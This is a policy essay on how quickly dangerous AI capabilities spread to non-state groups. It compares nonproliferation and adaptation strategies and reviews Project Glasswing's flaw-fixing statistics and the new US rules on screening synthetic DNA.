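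An open release shortens the wait even more for a poorer group. With $10,000, the formula gives a wait of 48 months at Epoch AI's best guess, but an open release still cuts it to between four and eight months. The group would then only need to pay to run the model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If the $1,000 that each Firefox attack cost with GLM-5.3 followed the same trend, an attack would cost $100 to $200 after one year.

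When groups are waiting for an open model to give them a capability, the most direct way to delay them further is to persuade its developer to release it later. Releasing it three months later would delay every group that depends on downloading it by up to three months, whatever the group's budget. But the developer of the next-best open model would have to wait too, and most of the leading open-model developers are in China. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse by such groups.

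### Nonproliferation and adaptation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that all countries, even rivals, have an interest in keeping powerful AI from terrorists. They propose a nonproliferation policy modelled on controls over weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect model weights from theft, and safeguards would stop people from misusing the models that companies offer.

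In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that keeping AI capabilities scarce is the wrong long-term goal. She agrees that terrorists will probably try to use advanced AI and that one attack could be catastrophic. But she argues that a capability only the largest developers can afford today will soon be cheap, and that a government trying to keep it scarce would have to watch more people every year and would still fail.

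Toner wants governments to treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". They can see from the leading models what criminals will soon be able to do, and use the time to prepare. She supports some limits on access because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it by letting preparation start earlier. She adds that many people who call for nonproliferation turn out to want only a delay of a year or two, so their practical disagreement with her is fairly small.

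*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides such preparation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. Prosecuting ransomware gangs might deter an attack on a hospital, updated software might block it, and good backups would let the hospital recover. These measures help regardless of which model the attackers used or how they got it.

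In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought that AI's dangers might justify stopping companies from releasing some products. They answer that restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by at most a few months, because open models are so close behind. If a country relies on restrictions alone, one breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could leave it unprotected.

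Peter Barnett of MIRI starts from similar facts but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments can control the large clusters that train leading models much more easily than the few chips that can run one. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments also cannot prove that its owner has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants them to be able to stop anyone from training such a model. They would also need to restrict research into more efficient training, which would make h larger in the formula. Otherwise, people could eventually train dangerous models on hardware too small to monitor.

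### Whether defence can keep up

Cybersecurity gives some support to the case for adaptation. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years automated tools, many of them free to download, have found software flaws faster than any person could. Attackers could use them, but defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems. The two researchers admit that earlier changes were painful, with teenagers taking large websites offline, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

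Defenders can have a harder time in biology than in software, where a fix for a flaw protects everyone who installs it. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for something harmful that a slightly weaker model helped design. A leading developer in such a field therefore cannot assume that its better model will cancel out the danger from older ones.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy but rejects their comparison of AI to earlier technologies. It argues that because AI is so unusual, a country cannot safely slow its defensive work while its adversaries improve their attacks.

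The level of protection needed depends on how much harm one successful attack would do. Suppose 200 groups each attempt one attack, and defences independently have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt. On average, two attacks would succeed, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Two successful ransomware attacks would be a good result for defenders, but two engineered pandemics could kill millions of people.

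If restrictions cut the number of attempts from 200 to 20, the chance of at least one success falls to 18 per cent. Improving the defences to stop 99.9 per cent of the original 200 attempts would have the same effect. An imperfect restriction can therefore be well worth having, even though it cannot rule out a pandemic.

### What control costs

Barnett's plan would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and let other countries verify compliance. To enforce limits on research, governments might have to keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a serious attempt to stop capabilities from spreading would lead to permanent licensing, with officials deciding which models and research the public could see. The most capable models would then stay with a few companies and the officials who approve their releases.

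Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a measure needs more justification if it responds to predicted harm, restricts people who have not caused that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 arguably did all three. Kapoor and Narayanan also describe a US senator's 1995 proposal to make it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. The eventual law was milder and applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

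But waiting to impose controls could make them more intrusive. Barnett argues that if a catastrophically dangerous model got out, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run it, whereas preventing its training would affect far fewer people. The argument is strong if governments can recognise the danger in time. If they misjudge it, they will have restricted a great deal of harmless research.

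### How well the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for training AI models. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes, building a bomb requires fissile material and building an advanced model requires advanced chips, and few countries have much of either. Chip factories and large data centres are also hard to hide.

The comparison with nuclear material is much weaker for a finished model. Unlike a model, stolen enriched uranium is missing from the place it came from, and the thief cannot copy it. The Bulletin also points out that nuclear inspectors can distinguish peaceful from military activity fairly clearly, whereas AI has no such line. For example, a model that can repair a bank's software can also attack it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*, safeguards like those for nuclear material are no longer enough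 once a model can run on local hardware.

Toner imagines a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its rough threshold for a possible bomb. If that amount fell as fast as Epoch AI estimates AI training costs fall, it would be 25 grams after three years. Inspectors would have to search far more places each year. Real uranium requirements have not fallen like this, so the nuclear rules have lasted for decades without governments having to tighten them that quickly.

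Enforcing nuclear non-proliferation has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though what must be controlled has stayed much the same. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that comparing AI to nuclear weapons creates unrealistic expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. Nuclear-style controls may fit AI best in biology, where making a weapon requires materials and equipment as well as a model.

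### What the delay bought in cybersecurity

The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was the clearest test so far of using a delay to strengthen defences. Project Glasswing's partners searched their own software for flaws, while Anthropic searched open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. After about a month, Anthropic reported that several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

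Fixing them was slower. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November on the dashboard that tracks its open-source work. They include findings by other Claude models.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, including 3,225 sent directly by Anthropic | 5,087 |
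| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them and under 2 per cent of the possible flaws.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, gives a much lower total of 217 fixes, taken from Anthropic's public list of individual findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, put the September total at 202. Over the next two months, Anthropic added almost 12,000 possible flaws to the list but marked only 15 more as fixed.

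The lower total is probably incomplete. Anthropic withholds a finding's details until its disclosure period ends, so the public list may lag behind the dashboard. VulnCheck could attribute 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes it counted. Neither total includes most of the partners' private work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that when Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own software, the fix does not appear on Anthropic's list.

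The people who check and repair software could not keep up with the possible flaws that the models found. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by 8 October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic's dashboard showed almost 9,000 more possible flaws but only a few hundred more reviews. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

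Anthropic now lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which moves some of the work to them. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports and assessed 34. Of those, he found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as low-severity ones. This accuracy rate is much lower than the 94 per cent on Anthropic's dashboard, but cURL is only one project, and the dashboard's rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed.

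Access to the best model was not the main obstacle to fixing flaws. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that the companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Paying more people to check and repair open-source software might therefore do more than giving more organisations a restricted model.

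Defenders had little time. About five months after the limited release of Mythos Preview began, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which could also build complete exploits by itself. That delay is less than twice the 90 days that someone who finds a flaw waits, by convention, before making it public. GLM-5.3 still lagged behind the best closed models, which may have given defenders some extra time against harder attacks.

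Outsiders still disagree about whether Glasswing prevented much harm. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. VulnCheck found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. Most may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed the useful ones first. VulnCheck also found more than 1,600 duplicates on Anthropic's list, which suggests that other people often find the same flaws, so leaving them unfixed is risky.

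A wave of attacks on ordinary people had not appeared by the autumn either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls of US adults in June and September found no detectable rise in cyber incidents after Fable 5's launch. But the polls covered only a few months, and people may not know that hackers have broken into a company holding their data.

### DNA screening and the longer wait in biology

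In 2025 Toner thought it was already clear that AI would soon help novices make known pathogens, so the adaptation buffer for that capability had begun. One defence she suggested was screening DNA orders. Laboratories often buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

Until November 2026, screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary in the United States. In May 2025, President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise the government's approach, but the new policy took 18 months. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing the journal *Science*, reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and new DNA-making machines from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen their orders. The requirements take effect in stages over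 340 days, with the last applying from October 2027.

The policy is a condition of federal funding, so it does not make screening a legal duty for everyone who sells DNA. It does not cover private companies or individuals spending their own money, although suppliers might decide to screen all their customers in the same way. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological risks, says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could close this gap and that a draft law already exists.

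The policy has other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed it but criticised its exemption for very short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it leaves out DNA-making machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter organisms without ordering new DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to carry out much of the policy and may not get enough money to do so.

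In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards so they can sell to American laboratories. This could spread screening without a treaty, but suppliers with no American customers would have little reason to take part.

Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 90 per cent of the suppliers that screen passed such a test, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would screen effectively (0.8 × 0.9). Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want to keep buyers from learning which suppliers have weak screening. A buyer who doesn't know this risks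 being reported at the first attempt.

Screening is also one of the quicker defences in biology. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would also help against natural pandemics but can take years. The American policy takes full effect in October 2027. If open models stay four to eight months behind the best closed ones, anyone will by then be able to download a model as capable as the best closed models of early or mid-2027.
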